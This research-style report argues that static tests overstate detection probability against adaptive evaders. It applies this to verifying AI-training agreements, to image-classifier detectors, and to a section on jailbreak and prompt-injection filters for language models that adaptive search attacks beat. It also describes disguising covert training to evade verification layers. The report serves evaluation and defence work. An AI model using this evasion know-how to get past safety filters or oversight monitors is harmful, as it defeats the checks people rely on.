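# Adaptive adversaries and the overestimation of detection probability by static testing

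## What a detection probability is, and how it depends on the tester

An agreement that limits what its parties may do usually needs a way to check that they comply. The party that checks is the verifier, and a party that breaks the rule and tries to escape notice is the evader. The verifier uses methods such as sensors, records and inspections. The usual measure of how well a method works is its detection probability, the chance that it raises an alarm when a violation is taking place. Nuclear inspectors plan their work around such figures, and researchers now publish them for methods that might one day be used to verify agreements on artificial intelligence (AI).

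A detection probability normally comes from tests in which someone plays the violator. How hard that person tries to evade detection can change the result by tens of percentage points. If the tester breaks the rule only in ordinary ways, the test measures how often the method catches ordinary violations, but an evader who has studied the method has a strong incentive to break the rule in other ways.

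A verifier may need to find out whether a data center is running undeclared AI training. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over many examples, and inference is the later use of the finished model to answer requests. Some proposed agreements would restrict training above a set amount of computation and leave inference unrestricted. The United States has used such a threshold domestically, for reporting. From October 2023 until January 2025, it required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The same chips can do both training and inference, and the verifier cannot rely on the operator's account of what they are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) treats the problem as a choice between two hypotheses, that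 the facility is running its declared workload or that the operator has replaced inference with a training run. An alarm is a decision in favor of the second.

### The layers that researchers have proposed

A verification layer is one method of checking compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six for large-scale AI: security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips do; network taps that intercept data passing between chips; analog sensors such as power meters, which help the verifier check that the declared computations add up to the expected total; whistleblower programs; interviews with staff; and national intelligence work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also discusses chip registries, physical inspections, and re-running part of the declared work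 in a data center that both sides trust. It also describes capping the bandwidth between small groups of chips tightly enough to cripple a training run spread over many groups, while still allowing text inference. Later papers develop particular layers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic in and out of a data center, so that the operator can later show that declared work accounts for it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests a verifier-owned current probe on the power supply of a single chip.

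All of that concerns sites the verifier knows about. Hidden sites are a separate problem, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives covert projects their own group in a catalog of 28 candidate mechanisms. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), current methods can find a large data center, but it is unclear whether they would find a facility the size of a rack.

Most of these layers are still proposals. Baker and colleagues expect that evaders will be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research and infrastructure advance a good deal. Scher and Thiergart are wary of layers that classify a chip's work from coarse outside measurements such as power draw, because a state could tolerate 20% slower training if that made the training look like inference. Many of these layers have no record of use, so the tests matter a great deal.

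### Two rates that belong together

The 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, defines detection probability as the probability of being able to identify an event of interest, such as the diversion of one "significant quantity" of nuclear material. It defines the false-alarm probability as the chance that the analysis shows material to be missing when nobody has diverted any. Inspectors set the false-alarm probability before they run the statistical tests, usually at a small value such as 1%, to limit the number of false anomalies they have to investigate.

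Neither the detection probability nor the false-alarm rate is meaningful alone, because a detector's usefulness depends on the difference between them at the same setting. An alarm that always rings has a detection probability of 100%, and an alarm with a cut wire has a false-alarm rate of zero. A device that rings at random 30% of the time flags 30% of violations and 30% of innocent cases, so its alarms carry no information.

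The setting is usually a threshold. The layer turns its measurements into a score, and the verifier decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also produces more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier reads counters built into Nvidia chips, report that it recognized 98.90% of training at a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, on undisguised workloads that were not in its training data. They point out that different users would want different thresholds. A regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would want fewer, to avoid wrongly accusing its customers.

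Even with a false-alarm rate of 3%, most alarms can be false if few sites are cheating. Suppose both of these rates applied to whole sites, and 10 of 1,000 monitored sites were cheating. The verifier would get about 10 true alarms and about 30 false ones at honest operators' sites. If every alarm leads to an intrusive inspection, the parties may well insist on a higher alarm threshold, which lowers the detection probability.

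Two detection probabilities are comparable only when they share the same false-alarm rate and observation period. Kimpson and colleagues state most of their results for five-minute stretches of power readings, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day holds 288 such stretches, so a verifier who tested each one separately would falsely accuse an honest facility nearly three times a day. For a whole day of observation, the researchers use a much stricter limit of 0.1% per run.

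### The average and the minimum

Even when the false-alarm rate and the period are fixed, the detection probability depends on how the evader carries out the violation. An evasion strategy is one way of carrying out the violation while trying to look compliant. The detection probability against strategy *a* is *d*(*a*), which already accounts for sensor noise and any random choice of what to inspect.

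In nuclear safeguards, for example, the IAEA treats detection in sampling as two steps. The inspector has to select a falsified item, and the measurement then has to show that it is false. An evader who wants to take ten containers' worth of material from a store of 100 identical containers could empty ten of them. By the agency's formula for sample sizes, an inspector who checks 26 containers at random then has about a 95% chance of opening at least one empty one, and an empty container is hard to mistake for a full one. The evader could instead take a tenth from every container. Every container the inspector opens is then falsified, so detection depends on whether the instrument can tell a container that is 90% full from a full one. This second strategy would fail against a precise scale but may be the better choice against a crude one. The amount stolen and the inspection are the same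 in both cases, but *d*(*a*) may be very different.

A static test is a test against violations that the tester picked without regard to how the layer works. They may be the most common ones, or the ones for which data happened to exist. If strategy *a* makes up a share *w*(*a*) of the trials, the test estimates a weighted average:

static estimate = sum of *w*(*a*) × *d*(*a*) over the tested strategies

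An evader who can choose has no reason to follow the tester's shares. The evader's best choice is the strategy with the lowest *d*(*a*), and this gives the worst-case detection probability:

worst case = minimum of *d*(*a*) over all strategies open to the evader

If the evader can use every tested strategy, the worst case cannot exceed the static estimate. The static estimate is a weighted average of *d*(*a*) over the tested strategies, so it is at least as high as the lowest *d*(*a*) among them. The evader may also have other strategies, but adding them cannot raise the minimum. The two figures are equal only if every tested strategy is equally easy to catch and the evader has none that is harder to catch.

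Take a layer that catches three strategies 99%, 95% and 20% of the time, and a tester who runs them in the proportions 60:35:5.

| Strategy | Share of trials | Detection probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 99% | 59.40 points |
| B | 35% | 95% | 33.25 points |
| C | 5% | 20% | 1.00 point |
| Static estimate | 100% | | 93.65% |
| Worst case (C alone) | | | 20% |

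The tester reports a detection probability of 93.65%, but an evader who uses strategy C is detected only 20% of the time. The overall figure also depends on the proportions of the strategies in the test, which the tester chooses. With the same layer, equal shares would have given 71.3%, and leaving C out would have given 97.5%. In 1,000 trials with the original mix, about 64 violations would get through, about 40 of them from the 50 trials of strategy C. Breaking the results down by strategy would reveal this weakness, which a single overall percentage hides.

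Even 20% is only an upper bound on the worst-case detection probability, since the evader may know a fourth strategy that nobody tested. This is why testers use adaptive attacks, which are evasion strategies designed, or found by searching, with knowledge of the particular layer. A static test samples strategies from a list, whereas an adaptive attacker searches for the strategy with the lowest *d*(*a*). The attacker may not find it, and how close they get depends partly on how much they know about the layer. Any strategy they find with a *d*(*a*) below the current upper bound still lowers that bound.

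The spread can be as wide in practice as in the invented example. Rahman and Tajdari first trained a classifier only on undisguised workloads, and it averaged 97.6% accuracy on held-out undisguised workloads. Against their first round of disguised training, its accuracy ranged from 96% to 6%, depending on the strategy.

Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a whole verification regime, which has to establish several things at once, for example that known data centers do only what their operators declare and that no hidden ones exist. A party that wants to minimize its chance of being caught will cheat wherever detection is least likely, so the regime's overall detection probability equals that of its weakest part. They caution that an evader might instead commit small violations in several places, each too small to notice. Splitting a violation this way is another strategy, and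 its *d*(*a*) may be lower than that of any other. Choosing at random between existing strategies cannot bring the detection probability below their minimum, because the result is an average of their detection probabilities.

The static estimate is still the right figure for a violator who pays no attention to the layer, such as a careless operator or one who does not know that a meter is there, provided that the tester's mix resembles what such people do. Kimpson and colleagues report results separately for an operator who makes no attempt to hide and for one who does. The error is to apply the static estimate to an operator who is trying to hide. The minimum, in turn, depends on which strategies count as open to the evader. If a tester includes one that no real evader could carry out, say because it requires forging readings that tamper-proof hardware protects, the resulting estimate may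 be too pessimistic.

### Two other reasons why a test can mislead

Sampling error is the familiar kind: with a limited number of trials, the measured rate may be too high or too low by chance. If the tester in the example draws each trial at random from the 60:35:5 mix, 1,000 trials give a result within about 1.5 percentage points of 93.65% in 19 cases out of 20. With 100,000 trials, the margin shrinks to about 0.15 points. More trials reduce sampling error, but they don't narrow the gap between 93.65% and 20%.

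The IAEA makes the same distinction for measuring instruments. Repeating a measurement reduces random error, which scatters around the true value, but not systematic error, which stays the same each time. A static test has this kind of systematic error when its result is used to predict how often an evader who can choose a strategy will be caught. The test is also least precise about strategy C, which determines the worst case. Only about 50 of 1,000 trials use that strategy, and ten catches in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 33%.

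A detector can also do worse in the field because conditions there happen to differ from those in the test. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on data from a single consumer graphics card and applied it to data-center chips, accuracy often dropped below 50%, even though nobody was trying to evade detection. Broader training data fixed the problem, and a classifier trained on eight chip models was right at least 99% of the time on the ninth. A verifier who corrects for an accidental shift by collecting data from the relevant conditions can expect the repair to last until those conditions change again, whereas an evader can look for the detector's weak points and respond to the repair.

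The same physical change can happen by accident or deliberately. Training at scale alternates between heavy computation and communication roughly once a second, and Kimpson and colleagues look for this rhythm in a facility's power draw. In real clusters the rhythm drifts because overheating chips, congested links and slow components lengthen some rounds of work, and a test that looks for one fixed frequency then loses the signal. An operator can also make the rhythm drift on purpose. A verifier can handle natural drift by building it into the detector and the test data, but the operator can still choose a pattern outside the range the verifier allowed for.

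## Machine-learning detectors before and after attackers studied them

For about ten years, researchers in machine learning have built detectors, tested them on known attacks and then seen other researchers defeat them. They have often published figures for the same detector from both the original tests and the later attacks. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories.

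An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a truck still looks like a truck to a person, but the classifier labels it an airplane. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate its gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the answer toward the wrong label. The attacker shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Experiments usually cap the change so that it stays invisible, such as at 8 steps per pixel on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The wrong label corresponds to the violation, and the attacker to the evader.

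### How detectors come to rely on the wrong features

Making classifiers resist such changes proved difficult, so several groups tried to detect altered images and reject them. This requires a feature that altered images have and natural ones lack. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel found one by breaking each image down into a weighted sum of standard patterns. In altered images, the patterns that hardly vary among natural images had unusual weights, and the detector checked for these.

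The difference was real, but Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced it to the blank margins of the test images. The images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits centered in a square grid, so the pixels along the border are almost always pure black. The usual attacks changed pixels everywhere, including the border, but an attacker who knows what the detector looks for can fool the classifier without changing the border pixels. When Carlini and Wagner restricted their changes to the common patterns, the detector missed them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, they found no such difference.

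A detector built from examples of violations relies on whatever features separate those examples from innocent cases. Some of these features are part of the violation, and others are habits of whoever produced the examples. A static test cannot distinguish between the two if its violations come from people with the same habits, because both kinds predict equally well. An attacker who studies the detector can drop the habits and still commit the violation. If the detector is a neural network, its gradient shows which changes will lower its score, so the attacker doesn't need to work out which features matter.

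### One detector against static and dynamic adversaries

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, tested their own detector against attackers who had not studied it and attackers who had. They attached a small second network to the middle of a classifier that labeled 91.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. This second network, the detector, estimated the probability that someone had altered the input. They trained it on 45,000 ordinary images and an altered copy of each.

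Their static adversary attacked the classifier and ignored the detector. The researchers scored the detector on an equal mix of natural and altered images, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored above 80% against every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, and above 90% against those that reduced it to below 10%. These scores are well above chance, even though people cannot see the changes to the images. They are not detection probabilities, because they combine missed attacks with false alarms.

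Their dynamic adversary had the detector's gradient as well. It searched for changes that maximized a weighted sum:

attack objective = (1 − σ) × classifier's error + σ × detector's error

The attacker ignores the detector at σ = 0 and tries only to pass it at σ = 1, which an unaltered image already does. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the detector's score fell close to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%.

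The researchers then hardened the detector by retraining it against the strategies that had beaten it. Throughout training, they generated new attacks against the current version of the detector, with σ chosen at random. The hardened detector scored above 70% at every value of σ, a large improvement. However, they tested it with the same attack they had used in training, so 70% is only an upper bound against an attacker with a different search method.

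### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested the detector of Metzen and colleagues along with nine others. They used a stronger search method than most of the original authors had and gave the attacker three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector is in place.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its internal numbers, which is also known as white-box access.
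- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its builders trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, finds changes that beat the substitute, and tries them on the real detector.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their authors had believed even against zero-knowledge attackers. None of the ten withstood an attacker with perfect knowledge. The results for four of them show how the figures moved:

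| Detector | Simple attacks caught | Stronger zero-knowledge attack caught | Success of perfect-knowledge attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "altered" category (MNIST) | nearly 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Separate network that judges the image (MNIST) | nearly 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Network of Metzen and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 99% | 81%, with 28% false alarms | complete, no rate given |
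| Randomized classifier (MNIST) | 96%, with under 1% false alarms | 75% | 98% |

Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of the Metzen detector on a fixed set of altered images, so their result applies to the original version, not the hardened one.

They also measured how far an attacker had to move an image from the original to succeed. Fooling the unprotected MNIST classifier took an average distance of 2.05. The first two detectors in the table raised it to 2.26 and 2.31, or roughly 10%. The randomized classifier raised it to 3.68, at which point people begin to notice the change. It was the hardest of the three MNIST detectors to evade but had the lowest catch rate against the zero-knowledge attack, so a verifier who picked the detector with the best static result would have chosen one that was easier to evade.

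The randomized classifier switches off random parts of the network and repeats the classification many times. A natural image tends to get the same label each time, whereas the label of an altered image tends to vary. The first perfect-knowledge attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner found that this was because they had written the attacker's objective in a form that their search method handled badly. They rewrote it to look for one image that would fool many randomized versions of the network at once, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped at the first attempt, they would have published a 60% detection rate for an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, the successful attack had to alter images by about five times the usual distance, although the changes stayed invisible. They judged the randomized classifier to be the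 only one of the ten defenses that was "not completely broken."

Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. The limited-knowledge attacker succeeded 98% of the time against the retrained classifier, the same rate as against an undefended classifier. The defense increased the distance the attacker had to move an input from the original by only 4%.

### Defenses that only hid the gradient

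By 2018, researchers had started to test their new defenses with gradient-based attacks, and several reported that the attacks failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Most aimed to label altered images correctly rather than detect them. All nine were claimed to resist white-box attackers, and none came with a mathematical proof.

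Seven of the nine defenses worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker. One of them, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of on-off digits. A tiny change in brightness usually flips none of the digits, so the gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. Other defenses altered the image at random before classifying it, or passed it through so many steps of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew extremely large. Images that fooled the classifier still existed within the permitted distance, but the usual search could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues restored a usable direction by replacing the blocked step with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over many random draws. They stayed within the limits set in each defense's paper, and beat six of the seven completely and one partly.

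| Defense | Accuracy under the authors' own attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image (ImageNet, a set of larger photographs) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| Redrawing the image with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |

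The paper proposing the resizing defense said that a stronger attack, covering more of the random choices, was computationally impossible. When someone ran that attack, the defense's accuracy fell to zero.

The published results for thermometer encoding already suggested that its white-box test was too weak. With adversarial training added, the defense kept 80% accuracy against the paper's white-box attack but only 67% against its black-box attacks, which were prepared on a different model without looking inside the defense. An attacker with more information can always ignore it, so a white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one. When it does worse, it has failed to find inputs that fool the model, and the model may be no more robust than it was without the defense.

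The two defenses that performed about as well as claimed both used adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples labeled with the correct answer. Aleksander Madry and colleagues generated new examples throughout training, each against the current state of the network. Their classifier kept 47% accuracy with changes of up to 8 steps per pixel. The other defense claimed 16% for changes half that size, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. These accuracies were much lower than those claimed for most of the failed defenses, and both teams had tested their defenses with strong attacks. Combining adversarial training with thermometer encoding kept only 30% accuracy, less than adversarial training alone, because the classifier had been trained against an attack that the encoding itself weakened.

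### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered image is only slightly easier than labeling it correctly, even though the detector only has to notice that something is wrong. The proof is a reduction, which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another.

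Suppose a detector is robust on a given picture out to a distance ε. It accepts the original picture and labels it correctly. For every altered version within ε, it either gives the right label or rejects the picture. Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier that is robust out to ε/2 and never rejects anything:

1. Run the detector on the altered picture. If it returns a label, use that label.
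2. If it rejects the picture, search all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one until you find one that the detector accepts, and use its label.

Suppose the attacker has changed the picture by at most ε/2. The search in the second step will find at least one picture, because the detector accepts the original, which is within ε/2 of the altered one. Any picture the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered picture, so it is within ε of the original by the triangle inequality. The detector either rejects or correctly labels every picture within ε of the original, so any such picture it accepts has the right label. The new classifier therefore fails only on pictures where the detector already failed. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

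The search in the second step makes this classifier impossible to run in practice. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can move up or down by up to four steps, there are as many as 10^2,900 images to check, and no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an acceptable one.

Even so, the construction is useful for judging claims about detectors. It uses the detector unchanged and needs no further training data. Tramèr argues that data, not computing power, is what limits robust classifiers today. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images and falls short only on new ones. Nobody knows how to turn extra computation into more robustness. If a detector's published results imply a classifier far better than any in existence, even an impractically slow one, then either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough or the results are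 wrong.

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. One had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art. The main reason was that most authors had tested against fixed attacks and treated the result as if it covered all attacks. Carlini and Wagner, and later Tramèr and others in 2020, had already broken several of the detectors.

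One of the 12 came with an adaptive test, and its result was even less plausible. The detector reportedly missed at most 5% of attacks on MNIST, at a false-alarm rate of up to 20%, when the attacker could change an image by a distance of 8.9. That is much more than the average distance between one digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker with that much room can turn one digit into another, so the attack used in the test must have been far weaker than the strongest available.

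The reduction does not prove any particular claim false. It also works in reverse, since a classifier robust out to ε/2 yields a slow detector robust out to ε. Tramèr checked this against defenses with mathematically proven robustness. The best classifier with proven robustness had 39% accuracy at 4 steps per pixel, and the best such detector had 37% at 8 steps, almost exactly what the theory predicts.

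The proof only works if the size of an evasion is measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that this condition fails for adversarial patches, where the attacker can change one contiguous area of an image as much as they like. There is no obvious way to define such a distance between an honest data center and one that is hiding a training run, so the theorem does not directly apply to most verification layers. A verifier could still ask what else would have to be true if a claimed detection rate were right.

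### Twelve defenses for language models

Attention has since moved to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their operators defend against two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to produce content its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email, file or web page that the model will read while working for someone else.

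In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 defenses against these attacks. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Earlier tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but those tests used fixed collections of known attacks or generic search methods with small computing budgets. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and put no tight limit on computation. They used gradients, reinforcement learning (a model learns by trial and error to write better attacks), and a search in which a language model keeps revising its most promising attempts. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time in the new tests.

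Four of the 12 defenses were filters, separate models that flag text as unsafe, so they are the closest to a verification layer. The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. After each attempt, the attackers could see the filter's verdict and confidence score. Many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged much more innocent text. The filters already had higher false-alarm rates than the other defenses.

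The remaining eight did no better:

- Of three defenses that adjust the model's instructions, two let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The third failed up to 98% of the time.
- Three defenses trained the model on known attacks. One of them had a reported success rate of 2%, and the new search raised it to 96%. Attacks on the other two succeeded every time.
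- Two defenses relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. The search beat one of them, MELON, 76% of the time without being told how it worked, and 95% of the time once the attacker had the full details. Against the other, the attackers redirected the model about as well as they could have with no defense in place.

The defenses cannot be ranked by these percentages, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one the way its own authors had, so the tasks, models and definitions of success differ. PIGuard may be harder to beat than the other filters, or this search may have been less suited to attacking it. The human competitors beat every defense they attacked, including PIGuard. On a subset of cases where the researchers compared the search and the humans directly, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans, taken together, 100%.

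Subtracting an attack success rate from 100% does not give a detection probability. An attack on a filtered system succeeds only if the text passes the filter and the model then obeys it, so some attacks fail for reasons unrelated to the filter. The attackers could also fail many times before they succeeded, with no penalty beyond the extra computation. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, for example, the researchers gave the attacker five attempts per session and counted the best one. An evader facing a real verifier may be caught on the first failed attempt, unless they can first rehearse on a copy of the detector.

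### Defenses that held up, at least in part

Adversarial training has the best record. When new attacks are generated throughout training, the modest robustness claimed for it has held up under repeated re-examination. Defenses with a mathematical proof are guaranteed to hold, but only against the changes the proof covers. Randomizing the classifier did not stop attackers but forced them to change the image much more, which could matter where large changes are difficult to make or easy to notice.

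In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a detector, a second network that checks a classifier's answers, on attacks aimed at both networks at once. They tested it against attackers who could see its score, including with attack methods kept out of its training. When attackers could change each pixel by at most 8 steps and the false-alarm rate was about 5%, between 51% and 58% of attacks got past the detector, depending on the image set. That was substantially better than the older detectors they tested in the same way. Up to 96% got through when the limit was instead on the total distance over the whole image, a kind of change the detector had never trained on.

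In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe even the narrow problem of small changes to images as largely unsolved after a decade. They expect the problem to be harder still for language models, because nobody has a good way to bound what an attacker may type or to define exactly what counts as harm. They also note the opposing view that a defense that works only some of the time may be enough in practice. Nasr and colleagues likewise consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

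### How far the results carry over to other detectors

The re-examined defenses are not a random sample of detectors. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on the subject, and Athalye and colleagues took every defense of a given type from one conference. Neither group picked out easy targets, so their results are good evidence that weakness was normal among newly published defenses at the time. Nasr and colleagues chose defenses that covered a range of techniques, and Tramèr chose detectors partly because their published figures were easy to convert. Publication probably adds another bias. New detectors get published because they did well in their developers' tests, and if those tests are static, they favor detectors that fit the tested attacks too closely. Researchers who fail to break a defense also have less reason to write up the attempt. The share of these defenses that were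 broken is therefore a poor estimate of how many sensors or inspection methods could be defeated.

Most of the attackers also had the detector itself or could query it as often as they liked, and many could see its score. A data-center operator may never see the score that a verifier's instrument produces, and may get only one try. Some results suggest that this limited access protects the verifier less than one would hope. Carlini and Wagner needed only a substitute detector trained on similar data, and the search against MELON mostly succeeded without knowledge of its design.

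The larger difference may be in what the evader has to give up. Someone altering an image controls every pixel and can change any of them without losing anything. A hidden training run has to carry out an enormous number of calculations and move the results between chips, and disguising that work may slow it down or require more hardware. If a layer measures something the violation requires, changing it makes the violation slower or more expensive, and the evader may have to give up part of the violation. A layer that relies instead on features that are typical of training runs but unnecessary has the same weakness as the detector that relied on black borders. Rahman and Tajdari's first classifier, which failed against some disguises, must have relied at least partly on such features.

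## What penetration tests and covert inspections found

Testers outside machine learning have attacked weapon systems, airport checkpoints, security seals and lie-detector examinations to find out how well they work. Most tests show that a prepared attacker can succeed, but very few show how much the preparation helped. Measuring that requires two tests of the same defense, one by people who know how it works and one by people who don't.

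In a penetration test, testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission, using the methods a real attacker might use. A red team imitates a particular adversary and may target staff and procedures as well as equipment, often without warning the people on duty. In a compliance check, an auditor only confirms that the required safeguards are in place, and in a vulnerability scan, a program looks for faults on a known list. Checks and scans cover only what their designers thought of, while a penetration tester can look for new faults or combine several minor ones into a serious attack.

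### Attacks on weapon systems

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviews reports of cybersecurity tests that military teams ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons in development. The teams found faults that threatened the weapon's mission in "nearly all" of the systems. GAO left out the names of the systems and tests to keep its report unclassified.

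One team of two people got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. The teams mostly used simple tools, some free on the internet. A few systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access.

Many weapon program officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. They cited the safeguards they had installed. One tested system limited what ordinary users could do, which would satisfy a checklist item, but it did not encrypt its internal traffic, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. In another case, the developers had fixed only one of 20 faults found in an earlier test, and the next team used unfixed faults to take control of the system.

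The results on detection are the most relevant to a verifier. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another deliberately made no attempt to hide, and the defenders still missed it. On a third system, the intrusion detector (software that flags suspicious activity) correctly recognized the attack, but its status was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention. Elsewhere, the system's logs recorded the attack, but nobody read them. A test of the sensor alone would have counted these last two cases as successes, although the operators never learned of the attack.

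GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of the faults in its weapons, because the testers worked under limits that would not apply to a real attacker:

| | Tests that GAO reviewed | Determined adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually a few days to a few weeks; one team had 41 hours | Months or years |
| Methods | Basic to moderate | Advanced, with detailed knowledge of the target |
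| Components | Generally no industrial control systems or counterfeit parts | Any component |
| Connected networks | A contractor's network off limits in one test, classified networks in another | Any route into the system |

Testers with little time look for the easiest way in and leave other faults unexplored. A longer search would probably lower the upper bound on the worst-case detection probability. The Pentagon's test office has noted that longer tests generally find more faults.

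Some program officials complained that the testers knew more than an enemy would. These results do not measure how much that knowledge helped, because GAO describes no case in which a second team repeated the attack with less information. The noisy team most closely resembled a naive violator, and if defenders miss even that team, an attacker's skill can do little to lower the chance of detection further.

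The Pentagon could make the comparison. GAO's 2021 follow-up, also called *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, describes two kinds of test that programs now use. In a cooperative assessment, testers examine the system to identify all of its significant faults. In an adversarial assessment, independent testers try to find a way in. One program had done two of each within a year. If both kinds of team attacked the same version of a system and recorded how often the defenders noticed, comparing the two rates would help show how much the extra access mattered. GAO did not examine testing in depth for the follow-up, which gives no such figures.

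The Pentagon's test office warned in 2019 that the gap between its test teams and state attackers was widening. In 2020, 14 of 42 major programs had not completed any cybersecurity assessment, but GAO found in 2021 that programs were testing more than before. In May 2025, the defense secretary ordered the test office to shrink from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO (2026) found that the cuts limited how many weapon programs the office could oversee and how closely.

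### Covert tests at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs or oversees passenger screening at 450 US airports. The Office of Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), which audits the TSA, has repeatedly tested this screening covertly. It published an unclassified summary of one round of tests as *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015). In November 2015, it testified to Congress that covert tests had helped it find failures in passenger and baggage screening (DHS OIG, 2015).

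John Roth, then the inspector general, said his office had tested the whole checkpoint under real conditions, and that technology, procedures and staff had all failed. A news story that quotes him, *TSA screening ineffective homeland security report 2015* (2015), reports that testers succeeded in 95% of their attempts to smuggle weapons and bombs. That would mean a detection probability of only 5%, but the figure comes from the press. Testing a whole checkpoint gives a realistic overall detection rate, because a smuggler has to get past everything at once, but it does not show how much each part contributed to that rate.

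Later rounds of testing found similar problems. DHS OIG (2017) reported weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures at checkpoints, and made eight recommendations. Good Morning America reported that the TSA accepted the findings. The inspector general described similar weaknesses in the screening of checked bags in *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022). Detailed results from both rounds are classified, so the public can tell that problems persisted but not whether the detection probability rose or fell.

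Because of the secrecy, the public also doesn't know what the testers knew about the equipment or whether anyone tried the same checkpoints with less knowledge, so the airport tests provide no public comparison between naive and informed attackers. The tests do avoid one common flaw, since screeners who don't know about a test cannot prepare for it.

In 2015, the TSA found deficiencies in how it ran its own covert tests. GAO (2019) added that the agency had set no time frames or milestones for dealing with the vulnerabilities those tests revealed. More recently, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department classified a key finding from red-team tests of the TSA as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people. The auditors were still waiting for the TSA to say whether it agreed with the findings and what it would do about them. Secrecy makes a successful evasion strategy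 harder for others to copy, but it can also hinder repairs, because the people who operate the defense have to know about a weakness before they can fix it.

### Tamper-indicating seals

Seals are the closest of these cases to treaty equipment. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) explains that a lock is meant to keep people out, whereas a seal only records that someone got in. A verifier who leaves a power meter at a data center, for example, needs to be able to tell later whether the operator has opened it. Defeating a seal means getting past it without leaving a sign that the verifier will notice.

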